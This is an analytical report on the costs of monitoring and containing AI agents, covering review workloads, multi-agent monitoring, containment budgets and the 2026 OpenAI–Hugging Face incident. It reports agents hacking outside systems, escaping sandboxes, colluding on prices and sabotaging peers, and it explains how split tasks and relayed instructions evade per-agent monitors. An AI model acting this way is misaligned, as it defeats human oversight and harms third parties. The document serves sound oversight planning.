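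The low number of alerts is weak evidence about how much the monitor missed, because either well-behaved agents or a monitor that overlooks most misconduct would produce few alerts. If two severe incidents had occurred, a monitor that catches 90% of such incidents would have had a 1% chance of missing both, and one that catches 20% would have had a 64% chance. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure the miss rate on real, open-ended work.

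Employees' reports provided a partial check on how much the monitor missed. The monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, as well as others that nobody had reported. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of reports. If a monitor catches all of 30 randomly chosen incidents, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. Employees' reports also aren't a random sample, because people report what they notice, and that misconduct is probably easier for a monitor to find too.

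OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later model, built to work alone for very long periods, that misbehaved during internal use in ways the company's evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that evaluates a session as a whole instead of single actions. When the monitor detects something suspicious, it can pause the session and prompt the user to decide whether the alarm is false.

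Asking the user avoids a central queue, and the user knows what the task was for but also wants it finished. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been tuning it to interrupt less often without weakening the protection. If most of the alarms are false, users may learn to dismiss them, just as they learned to approve permission prompts.

### Reviewing the finished work

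Someone usually also has to check what the agent produced. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 about how they supervise coding agents. Most rarely watched an agent while it worked. They focused on setting limits, agreeing on a plan and splitting the task into small pieces before the run, and on reviewing the result afterwards.

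Reviewing was slow because the developers hadn't written the code. One of them spent quite some time working out how the agent's code worked to make a change as small as a font size. Each correction also needed another review, since the agent might have changed other things while fixing the fault. A developer who rereads all of a 500-line change after each of four attempts reads 2,000 lines. Reading the code can therefore take up the time that the agent saves by writing it.

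The developers had found four ways to read less:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, and checked the plan instead of the work.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the agent's summaries and output for anything that looked odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

The last is the most worrying, because it removes the check where the reviewer is least able to judge. Relying on tests is more defensible if a person has examined them. Some developers also adjusted their effort to the stakes, which is sensible when attention is limited. One read every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent work freely on demonstrations.

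The interviews can't show how many errors these shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same company as the researchers, and they mostly gave their agents small tasks. Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Reviewers therefore have much more to check at once, and the pressure to take shortcuts has probably grown since 2025.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at overseeing them. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. As a machine takes over routine work, its operators get less practice and lose track of what is happening, but they still have to step in for the rare cases that need the most skill. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies may train their models on users' approvals.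 If tired users approve whatever is easy to skim, training could reward agents for confident summaries that discourage a closer look.

Anthropic's experiment supports the part of this argument about attention within a session. The evidence for lasting loss of skill comes mostly from research into other kinds of automation, studies of people who use chatbots, and users' own reports. Such a loss is plausible among people who supervise agents, but nobody has yet measured how much worse a reviewer becomes after a year of doing so.

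Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions, often as part of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Experienced users of Claude Code have adapted, however: they give fewer approvals and interrupt more often. It is unclear whether this makes them safer, because that depends on whether they notice problems in time.

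A firm can estimate how much staff time several of the proposed remedies would take. A ten-minute break in every hour would raise the team in the earlier example from about ten reviewers to between 12 and 13. Moving people between tasks, or having them regularly do the work without AI, would take more hours. Reviewing related changes in a batch saves time, but it is suitable only for changes that the firm can still undo.

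Planting known errors among the alerts looks especially worthwhile because it shows how much misconduct reviewers catch and adds little work. If the firm adds 20 planted cases to each day's 1,000 alerts, the workload rises by 2% and each reviewer has two planted cases a day to find. After five days, the firm has 100 results. If reviewers caught 80 of them, their true catch rate is probably within eight percentage points of 80%, at least for misconduct that resembles the planted cases. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such tests are also a form of workplace surveillance, which employers could misuse to judge performance.

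### The price of a human decision

A firm can estimate the cost of escalation before it deploys an agent. To predict how many decisions will go to a person, *The Stochastic Gap* treats a business process as a series of states, such as "invoice received" or "price changed". Its cost formula then becomes

C = c_A × E[T] + (c_H − c_A) × Σ D(s)G(s)

Here c_A and c_H are the costs of an autonomous and an escalated decision, and E[T] is the average number of decisions in a case. D(s) is the average number of times a case passes through state s. G(s) is 1 if the firm's rule sends decisions in that state to a person and 0 if it doesn't. If one case in ten includes a price change, and sending that change to a person costs an extra $3, escalating price changes adds 30 cents to the average cost of a case.

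The rule escalates a state to people if the records contain too few earlier examples of it, if what happens next is too uncertain, or if too much money is at stake. A new kind of case has no history, so at first the rule sends every instance to people, which is one way variety raises h.

The paper tests the formula on 251,734 cases from a multinational company's purchasing records. A simple simulated agent learned the most common next step in each state from the earliest 80% of the cases and then handled the rest. The limit on uncertainty is in bits. A choice between two equally likely steps has one bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely steps has two.

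| Uncertainty allowed | Human decisions per case | Cases completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| 2 bits | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 45.2% |

Switching from the strictest of these rules to the loosest avoids 1.12 human decisions per case but spoils about one more case in ten. If a human decision costs an extra $3.75 (five minutes at $45 an hour), the loosest rule saves $4.20 per case. The switch saves money overall only if each additional spoiled case costs the firm less than about $40. A second version of the paper's formula accounts for this trade-off by adding a penalty for every mistake the agent makes alone.

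The completion rates are low because the agent only imitates the most common step, and any other step counts as an error. A modern language model might do much better. But the results are too favourable in counting every human decision as correct. If people were right only 90% of the time, roughly 40% of cases would be completed correctly under the strictest rule and 37% under the loosest. Stricter escalation would then bring only about a third as much benefit for the same reviewer hours.

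Even if an agent escalates only a minority of its steps, most cases can still involve a person. On the full set of records, with a limit of 2 bits, the agent could take 72.2% of steps alone, but only 49.6% of cases ran from start to finish without a person. With a limit of 1.5 bits, it could still take more than half of the steps alone, but only 7.1% of cases ran without a person.

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that for an AI agent doing customer service in banking, human oversight accounts for 70 to 75% of the costs that vary with use, and tokens for 20 to 25%. McKinsey doesn't explain how it arrived at these shares, and they describe only one use in a heavily regulated industry. The human share would be smaller for tasks such as writing code, which McKinsey says use far more tokens.

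The shares are at least plausible. McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review 10 to 20% of the agent's runs when it opens new accounts. If they review 15%, and each review takes $10 of an expert's time, oversight costs an average of $1.50 per run. Tokens would then have to cost roughly 50 cents per run, about the same as the one-hour coding session priced earlier, to make up 20 to 25% of the variable costs.

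Cheaper models would not reduce such a bill by much. If oversight is 72% of the variable cost and tokens are 23%, halving the price of tokens cuts the total by less than 12% and raises oversight's share to about 81%. Reviewing 10% of the runs instead of 20% would halve the cost of oversight and save the bank more than free tokens would.

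## Does a group of agents cost more to oversee than the same agents separately?

The cost calculations so far assume that 1,000 agents do 1,000 separate jobs, but many agents work in groups. One agent may split a task among sub-agents, or several may write to the same code and database. In the cost model, I(N) is the cost of watching how agents affect one another. It is zero if the agents never affect one another, but it reached $50 million for 100,000 agents in the example where someone had to watch every pair.

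### What a monitor misses when it reads one agent at a time

An attacker can split a harmful task so that each agent's part looks ordinary. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cites a 2025 espionage campaign in which hackers divided the work among Claude sub-agents and got past Anthropic's monitoring. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a standard monitor, which reads one record at a time. The monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation but only about 20% of those spread over several accounts.

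Splitting a harmful task into pieces doesn't always hide it from a monitor. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) scores monitors by AUROC, the chance that a monitor rates a random harmful case as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. An existing detector scored 0.82 to 0.84 on tasks that were simply cut into pieces. When every piece looked harmless, it did no better than guessing, even with the pieces pasted together. A method that looked for coordination across the pieces scored 1.000. A firm may therefore have to build a new kind of monitor as well as collect its records in one place.

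Agents can also pass planted instructions to each other. Suppose the online shop's customer-service agent reads a message containing one and repeats it in a request to the payments agent. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out that in a sub-agent's record, the agent that assigned the task takes the place of the user. A monitor that checks only whether the payments agent is obeying its user would therefore find nothing wrong. Anderson cites research in which it was easy to stop instructions from spreading between agents, but adds that realistic spread may be hard to simulate.

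Other failures come from sharing resources. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they had no other way to coordinate. They began checking the queue 30 times a second, and in one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. A single request is harmless, so the problem is visible only in the total.

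In another of Anthropic's experiments, three agents each had instructions to rewrite the same program in a different language. They soon sabotaged one another, for example by disabling accounts. Separate monitors might well have flagged the sabotage, but only someone who compared the agents' instructions could have seen that they conflicted, because each agent's instructions were reasonable on their own. A list of which agent is working on what would reveal the conflict before the work starts, and the cost of keeping that list grows in proportion to the number of agents.

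Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. When 30 agents started a programming project at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. Suppose a firm runs 1,000 copies, each with a one-in-1,000 chance per day of deleting the wrong file. If their mistakes are independent, the firm loses about one file a day, and loses more than five in a day only about once in four or five years. If all the copies make the mistake on the same day, the firm loses 1,000 files about once every 1,000 days and none on the other days. The average loss is the same, but the firm needs enough backups and staff to handle losing 1,000 files at once.

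Shared faults make some checks cheaper. A test that finds a fault in one copy has probably found it in all of them, and sampling is more likely to catch a fault that recurs. But stopping the other copies in time is difficult. The monitor may also share the fault if it runs on the same model, which is one reason Anderson recommends using a different model for the monitor, ideally from a different family.

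Firms can miss patterns because different teams hold the records. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a company with 45 customer-service agents across three departments that each have their own monitoring system. A small rise in errors could look like chance in one department but stand out if it appeared in all three.

### How many links are there to watch?

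A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, but if each agent works with only k partners, only nk/2 of those pairs work together. If all messages pass through one logged channel, the monitor can read the channel instead of watching each pair, and its cost depends on the volume of messages. The table assumes four partners per agent in the third column and 20 messages per agent in the fourth.

| Agents | All pairs | Links with four partners each | Messages in one channel |
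|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 20 | 200 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |

The second column grows with the square of n, and the other two grow in proportion to n. At the earlier price of $0.01 per link, limiting each of 100,000 agents to four partners cuts the interaction cost from $50 million to $2,000. Whether the cost grows linearly or quadratically therefore depends on the system's design.

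The number of links can still be a poor guide to the number of messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design. Compared with a single agent, agents that worked independently and pooled their answers took 58% more turns. Agents that debated each other took 263% more, and agents under a coordinator took 285% more. A coordinator needs only one link to each agent, but in these tests it used those links so often that having fewer of them didn't reduce the number of turns.

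Kim and colleagues found that, across all the designs, the number of turns grew roughly as (n + 0.5)^1.724, where n is the number of agents. At that rate, doubling a large team would multiply the turns by about 3.3, compared with 2 for linear growth and 4 for quadratic growth. But the teams had at most four agents, and the formula averages over very different designs, so it provides little evidence about a fleet of 1,000.

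The study also measured only the agents' work, not the cost of monitoring it. If a monitor reads each turn once, its cost rises in proportion to the agents' cost. Monitoring then costs more per agent as the team grows, but the overhead, meaning monitoring cost as a share of the agents' cost, stays about the same. The overhead can fall if every agent reads every message in a shared channel, because the agents' reading grows with the square of the number of agents while the monitor reads each message only once.

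A firm can avoid both costs by using a single agent where a team doesn't help. In Kim and colleagues' tests, teams did up to 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis but 39 to 70% worse on a planning task. Using one agent for the planning task would have improved the result and left no interactions between agents to monitor.

Agents may also form links that nobody planned. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately communicated and acted together. According to METR's figures in the article, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A firm can't assume that I(N) is zero just because its design has no links. It has to enforce the separation, which raises the isolation cost, s.

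Agents can also coordinate without exchanging messages. Anthropic had three to eight agents set prices for the same product. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers. A monitor that read only messages would have missed this, so monitors also have to compare the agents' actions.

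Where a private channel exists, reading it can help a lot. In *Colosseum* (2026), a model read the private messages of colluding agents and reported any plotting to the whole group. The colluders' average advantage fell from 3.8 points of reward to 0.4. This estimate comes from only 40 pairs of runs, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 6.1 points.

### The cost of connecting the evidence

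When agents communicate through a single logged channel, the cost of monitoring grows linearly with the number of agents only if the monitor reads each message once. It may have to reread earlier messages, as with a long task by a single agent. Suppose 1,000 agents each send 20 messages of 500 tokens. Reading every message once with a monitor priced like Claude Haiku 4.5 costs $10. If the monitor instead rereads the whole channel whenever a message arrives, it reads about 100 billion tokens, which costs $100,000. With ten times as many agents, reading each message once costs $100, and rereading the channel costs $10 million.

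Brown and colleagues designed a monitor that avoids most of this rereading:

1. A standard monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. Another model turns the record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, so that similar records have similar numbers.
3. The system compares the embedding with the centres of existing clusters of similar records and adds the record to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one.
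4. If the request looks suspicious enough, or enough moderately suspicious records from different accounts have gathered in the cluster, a language model reads the most relevant ones together.

The third step saves the most computing. Suppose there are a million earlier records, each with an embedding of 1,000 numbers. Reclustering all the records for every request would take on the order of 10¹⁵ operations. Comparing the new record with each earlier one would take 10⁹, and comparing it with 1,000 cluster centres takes 10⁶. The computing needed per request then depends on the number of clusters, which should grow more with the variety of the work than with the number of agents.

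In simulated traffic, this monitor caught the distributed attacks about 30% earlier than the standard one and added negligible delay for about 99% of requests. It also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers reused the same tricks on several accounts, but its advantage narrowed as the volume of harmless traffic grew very large. So even if computing costs stay manageable, protection can get worse with scale, and a firm may have to escalate more cases to keep the same level of protection.

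Finding out which agent caused a failure costs more than spotting the failure. *POIROT* (2026) has the agents report on what happened, question one another and vote on who was at fault. Reports and votes alone cost 5 to 23 times as much as having one model read the log once. Adding the questioning raised this to 80 to 110 times as much in a test with 12 agents, because each question meant sending an agent's whole history again. The full procedure beat the single reading in eight of nine comparisons. The questioning contributed the least to accuracy, so a firm could drop it and keep most of the benefit.

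Such investigations are affordable if failures are rare. If one run in 100 fails, and investigating a failure costs 100 times as much as reading one log, all the investigations together cost as much as reading every log once.

### When one agent trusts another

Dividing work among agents can also make it safer. Anthropic explains that a sub-agent can shield the main agent from untrusted text, much as the second model does in CaMeL. For example, a sub-agent could read suppliers' emails and give the shop's main agent only the facts it needs.

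The main agent may trust the sub-agent's answer more than it would have trusted the original email, because the answer came from another agent in the same system. Suppose a forged email says that a supplier has changed its bank account. The sub-agent correctly extracts the new account number but doesn't mention that it came from an outside email, and the main agent pays the forger.

The firm can label each fact with its source, as CaMeL does, or require a second source before any payment to a new account. Both measures add engineering work, and the second also delays those payments.

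Claude Code's auto mode adds two checks each time the main agent hands a task to a sub-agent. When the main agent delegates the task, a classifier checks whether it fits what the user wanted and can refuse it (InfoQ, 2026). When the sub-agent returns its result, a second check can only warn, according to Anthropic. The sub-agent's own actions go through the usual checks in between. A main agent that gives one task to each of 50 sub-agents therefore needs 100 extra checks. The number of extra checks grows linearly with the number of sub-agents, as long as they don't keep handing work back and forth.

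Better models may need less of this protection. Anthropic tested how well agents choose a route when one of their four sources lies. Nobody told the agents that a source might be unreliable, but they could have worked it out from overlaps between the reports. As the lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while the stronger Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

Simply making agents more suspicious of one another to improve safety could lead the firm to worse decisions. In another test, groups of four had to choose between two options, with the decisive facts split among the members. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of other models only 17 to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Agents that distrust one another would probably do even worse at such tasks.

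### Few experiments vary the number of agents

Researchers have published very little on how the quality or cost of monitoring changes as a group of agents grows. *LumiMAS* (2025) reports finding no earlier work on detecting failures in multi-agent systems. More than a year later, *AgentSoV* (2026) found no benchmark for deciding where to place monitors in such a system on a limited budget. Its method checks only the stages of work that best distinguish between possible sources of error.

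*Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on simulated auctions with 25, 50, 75 and 100 bidders. In each auction, 10 or 20% of the bidders belonged to a cartel that tried to keep prices low. Its members coordinated by passing each other internal model states instead of text, so a public transcript would not show the coordination. The monitor learned what normal exchanges look like and flagged unusual ones that also pushed bids down. Its AUROC was at least 0.917 at every auction size.

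At the largest size, with 100 bidders, the monitor checked at most 20 of the 9,900 possible sender-receiver pairs, or 0.202%. It could check so few because the researchers had arranged the cartel in fixed pairs and knew who its members were. An operator that didn't know the members would have to check every bidder. That would take 100 checks, about 1% of the possible pairs, if all the bidders worked in fixed pairs, but could take all 9,900 if any bidder could contact any other.

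The bidders in the larger auctions were copies of one small model. In tests with pairs of agents, the average AUROC was 0.993 when both agents used the same kind of model and 0.854 when they didn't. Mixing models should make it less likely that all the agents fail together, but on this evidence it also makes them harder to monitor. Like probes, the method needs access to the models' internal states.

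### Shared identities and records

Part of the cost of monitoring interactions between agents is working out which records belong together. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes systems that many firms could share. An agent ID would identify one running copy of an agent and link to details such as which tools it may use. Identity binding would connect the agent to a person or company that can answer for what it does. With separate channels for agent traffic, a monitor would not have to sort agent traffic from human traffic.

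IDs can reduce how much a monitor has to read. A message to 50 agents appears in 51 records, the sender's and each recipient's. If the message has the same ID in every record, the monitor can recognise the copies and read it once. IDs also help a firm stop the right agent. In Claude Cowork, for example, the firm can revoke one session's credentials without locking out the user. Anthropic has not settled whether agents should generally have their own identities or inherit the user's. If 500 agents acted under one employee's identity, outside services might log everything they did as that employee's actions.

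A shared format for activity records would save engineering work. Srikumar and Nguyen suggest it should show which model ran, which tools it called and what data it accessed, with privacy rules built in from the start. If 20 firms' agents deal with one another and each firm keeps records in its own format, comparing records between every two firms would take 190 translations between formats. With a shared format, each firm would convert its records once, for a total of 20 translations.

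The saving depends on other firms joining in. Chan and colleagues note that an agent ID is useful only if others recognise it, whereas tools for intervening in an agent's actions or undoing them help the first firm that adopts them. A single company that runs all its own agents can introduce IDs and a common format at once. Separate companies may each wait for the others to act, and until they agree, each can monitor only its own side of a conversation between their agents.

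Companies must also decide who keeps the shared record. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested such a record in a simulated town where agents running on the model Grok could steal from and attack one another. Every action became a signed entry in the record. Signing alone left crime unchanged, so someone must also act on the record for it to protect anyone. When agents reported crimes, 92% of the reports could be proved from the record, compared with 42% when the agents relied on witnesses.

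The researchers then divided the agents among three organisations. An honest central host, using rules that refused harmful actions in advance, prevented all crime. When the host cheated, it let its own agents commit 71 crimes. A record that every organisation checked for itself stopped the same cheating in all ten runs. Two of the researchers designed the protocol behind this record, though they registered their plans in advance and published their data. They tested only one model, and a single agent committed most of the crimes.

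If each of g organisations adds the same number of entries and checks everyone's entries, the total number of checks again grows quadratically, so doubling g quadruples it. The checks could stay affordable for a long time if they are simple rules that a computer can apply almost for free. Checks that need a language model would be far more expensive, but firms that trust one another enough to share a single monitor would pay for each check only once.

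## How much containment is worth paying for?

A firm can always add another monitor or reviewer, but at some point the next dollar of containment prevents less than a dollar of damage. To find that point, the firm has to estimate the expected loss, which is the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage it would do. If the online shop's bug-fixing agent has a 2% chance per year of ruining a copy of the code, and restoring the copy costs $5,000, the expected loss is $100 a year.

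Anthropic observes that better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, while the possible damage grows as agents gain abilities and access. Suppose the shop's next model is only a quarter as likely to fail, so the shop trusts it with the payments database, where a failure would cost $2 million. The expected loss is now 0.5% of $2 million, or $10,000 a year, which is a hundred times as large as before.

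The probability that an agent causes harm may not keep falling as models improve. Anthropic notes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions. A firm that leaves an agent unused also loses the value of its work, which Anthropic says is growing as agents take on work that once required a person or a team. A firm should therefore run an agent if its work is worth more than the cost of running and containing it plus the expected loss that remains. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview failed a test of this kind and held it back because the damage it could do, or its blast radius, was too high.

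### The Gordon-Loeb model

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland worked out how much a firm should spend on security in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In their model, a firm faces a probability v of a breach that would cost it L. Spending z on extra security lowers the probability to S(z). The net benefit is the reduction in expected loss minus the money spent:

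(v − S(z)) × L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each further dollar lowers the probability by less than the one before. The firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar. They solved this for two families of S:

S(z) = v / (αz + 1)^β  and  S(z) = v^(αz + 1)

Here α and β describe how well the spending works, and β is at least 1. In both families, the best amount to spend is never more than vL/e, where e is about 2.718, or about 37% of the expected loss without the extra security. In the first family, the limit rises with β, from 25% when β is 1 to 30% when β is 2, and it approaches 37% as β grows.

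Suppose the shop's payments agent has a 5% chance per year of doing $2 million of damage, an expected loss of $100,000 a year. If the first family applies with β = 1 and α = 1/10,000, the first $10,000 spent on containment halves the risk.

| Spent on containment | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| $21,600 | $31,600 | $53,200 |
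| $40,000 | $20,000 | $60,000 |
| $90,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |

The best amount is (√(αvL) − 1)/α, or about $21,600. Spending $90,000 would make the agent much safer, but the firm would be no better off than if it had spent nothing. The 37% is a ceiling and not a target: spending the full $36,800 would cost the shop about $5,000 a year more than the best amount. (In all these sums, z has to include the delays and lost work that containment causes, as well as the invoices.)

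With the same α, extra containment isn't worth buying if the expected loss is $10,000 or less, because even the first dollar spent reduces that loss by no more than a dollar.

In the model, the best amount to spend also grows with the number of agents. If the shop runs ten payments agents, the expected loss is $1 million. The best amount to spend on containment that protects all ten at once, such as a better-designed sandbox, is $90,000, or 9% of the loss. But if each agent needs its own monitoring, the same reduction in risk takes ten times as much money, and the best amount is $216,000, ten times the amount for one agent.

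Containment may also become less effective as models improve. Srikumar and Nguyen quote Google's forecast for its own agents that "it will take increasingly costly measures to contain and oversee them." Suppose halving the risk from a single payments agent costs $20,000 instead of $10,000. The best amount to spend rises only slightly, from $21,600 to $24,700, but the remaining expected loss rises from $31,600 to $44,700. If halving the risk cost $100,000, the shop should buy no extra containment and would have to either accept the whole risk or take away the agent's access.

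### Where the 37% limit breaks down

The limit depends on the shape of S. In *On the Gordon & Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006), Jan Willemson constructed a case that meets Gordon and Loeb's general conditions but where the best amount to spend is half of the expected loss. Under slightly looser conditions, the best amount can come close to the whole expected loss. Some containment plausibly works like this. If cutting off every route from the payments agent to the open internet took $60,000 of engineering and removed the whole $100,000 risk, the full $60,000 would be worth paying. Half the work would achieve nothing, because the agent could still get out through any route left open.

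A bigger difficulty is that firms have to guess v, even after a fleet of agents has run for a year without a serious incident. If incidents are random and independent, a fleet that averages three serious incidents a year would still have a year without one 5% of the time. At $2 million per incident, a year without one is therefore compatible with an expected annual loss anywhere from zero to $6 million. With the α used above, the best amount to spend could be nothing or $235,000.

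A record can also look clean because nobody has found an incident yet. An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website in June 2026, but the public didn't learn of it until September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). A firm with low monitoring coverage will tend to underestimate its expected loss and so conclude that it doesn't need more.

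The model also assumes the firm bears the whole loss. If $1.5 million of the payments agent's $2 million in damage falls on customers who never get compensation, the shop's own expected loss is only $25,000. Under the same formula, it would then spend $5,800 instead of $21,600.

It can take months to determine how much of the loss the firm will bear. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power so that his company's users could build cyber defences. This was a public demand, not a lawsuit. In the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), US states said they intended to take "decisive action" to protect their citizens. OpenAI could hardly have estimated the cost of either response before the incident.

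Finally, the model treats a 5% chance of losing $2 million as equivalent to a 0.1% chance of losing $100 million. A firm that would survive the first loss but not the second has good reason to pay more to avoid the second.

### What weak containment cost OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI's experience gives some idea of what goes into L. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped all frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then went through the workloads one by one to decide which could resume. The two-week training pause that followed applied to the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run went on hold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the workloads still on hold in mid-August included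 many that involved Astra or hacking research. The News International's *OpenAI reveals how much researchers spend on AI coding* (2026) also reports a 59% cut to one class of GPU allocation. (GPUs are the chips that run AI models.)

OpenAI says that meeting the new standards brought "great cost and delays" but gives no amount. The delays could easily be the largest part of the cost. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $6.7 billion and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter (Liu, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Sam Altman said the two-week pause in frontier model training would affect later releases but not the next one. If a later model arrives two weeks late, and OpenAI loses 5% of its revenue in those two weeks, the pause costs about $52 million.

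The cost of the investigation is better documented. OpenAI is searching about 50 petabytes of records (50 million gigabytes) for other cases in which its agents overstepped. Kitson (2026), in *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*, reports that this costs more than $500,000 a day. Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, reports that OpenAI had spent 3 million GPU hours on the investigation by 5 August. Three infrastructure experts valued those hours at $4 million to $15 million, with about $7 million as a safe estimate. That estimate works out to about $410,000 a day over the 17 days since OpenAI had detected the suspicious activity, which suggests that Kitson's later figure is about right.

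At $500,000 a day, the investigation would have cost about $39 million by 5 October, and each further month would add $15 million. OpenAI has said the review could take months, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026). Storing 50 petabytes would cost about $1 million a month at the price used earlier for logs, so reading the records costs about 15 times as much as keeping them. Forlini cautions that OpenAI may have diverted computing from its research budget instead of buying more, in which case it gave up research rather than spending extra money.

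Zahn reports in *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents* that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. Kitson notes that a notification doesn't necessarily mean an agent got into the organisation's systems. In Australia, OpenAI also promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force.

Some of these costs will end and others won't:

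| Cost | How long it lasts | Would earlier monitoring have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause | One-off | Partly |
| Largest run on hold | One-off, length unknown | Partly |
| Moving workloads to safer environments | Mostly one-off | No |
| Reviewing 50 petabytes of old records | One-off, over months | Largely |
| Monitoring at roughly 20% of the inference it covers | Recurring | No, it would have started sooner |
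| Staff on call day and night | Recurring | No, it would have started sooner |

A firm may have to pause training more than once. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes another pause, which followed a separate escape on 20 September, when a research model found a gap in a network filter. If a firm has to stop training every few months, it should budget for pauses as a recurring cost rather than a one-off.

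OpenAI's technical report on the July incident says the company's current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That judgment was made in hindsight, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity, but the staff on call traced it to a hacking evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop the run.

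Even if OpenAI had responded in time, it would still have faced much of the cost. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its policy also committed it to pausing development once it rated Astra's hacking ability as critical, and it would have needed stronger sandboxes for Astra anyway.

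Srikumar and Nguyen write that monitoring built after a breach is always more expensive than monitoring built in advance. This comparison leaves out firms that never have a breach. A firm pays for early monitoring whether or not it would have had a breach, but pays for a clean-up only if one happens. If monitoring costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million clean-up, it pays for itself only if the chance of needing that clean-up is above 10%.

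The same reasoning applies to OpenAI, where the $39 million for the investigation would have paid for monitoring $195 million worth of inference at an overhead of 20%. OpenAI's revenue and operating loss imply total costs of about $19 billion in one quarter, so the inference it left unmonitored may well have cost more than $195 million. Avoiding the cost of the investigation might therefore not have been enough to justify monitoring everything. The case for doing so rests more on the delayed research, the legal threats and the harm to other organisations, which are the hardest losses to price.

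### Monitoring in proportion to risk

A firm can set the level of monitoring for each agent by what is at stake, as Srikumar and Nguyen propose with their example of the note-taking and loan-checking agents.

The average overhead is each tier's overhead multiplied by its share of the agents' work, added up. Suppose a bank spends $1 million a year on running agents, 90% of it on meeting notes and 10% on loans. Light monitoring adds 1% to the cost of the work and strong monitoring adds 20%. With light monitoring for notes and strong monitoring for loans, the average overhead is

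0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

If the bank later takes on riskier work, so that loans make up half of the total, its average overhead rises to 10.5%, even though neither kind of monitoring has become more expensive. A firm that extends its agents from notes to loans should therefore expect the change in work alone to raise its overhead.

To see whether the saving is worth it, suppose that without monitoring, the loan agents would cause an expected loss of $200,000 a year and the note-takers $10,000. Suppose also that light monitoring prevents 30% of each loss and strong monitoring prevents 90%.

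| Policy | Average overhead | Monitoring | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light for everything | 1% | $10,000 | $147,000 | $157,000 |
| Strong for everything | 20% | $200,000 | $21,000 | $221,000 |
| Light for notes, strong for loans | 2.9% | $29,000 | $27,000 | $56,000 |
| The same, with a quarter of the loan work labelled as notes | 2.4% | $24,250 | $57,000 | $81,250 |

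The two tiers together cost the bank about a quarter as much as strong monitoring everywhere and leave only slightly more risk. In the last row, a labelling mistake adds $30,000 of expected loss but saves $4,750 on monitoring, so the bank's accounts would show it as a saving.

The opposite mistake does much less harm. If the bank labels the same amount of note-taking as loan work, it wastes about $4,750. With these figures, an agent of uncertain risk belongs in the strong tier if the chance that it can do as much damage as a loan agent is above about one in six.

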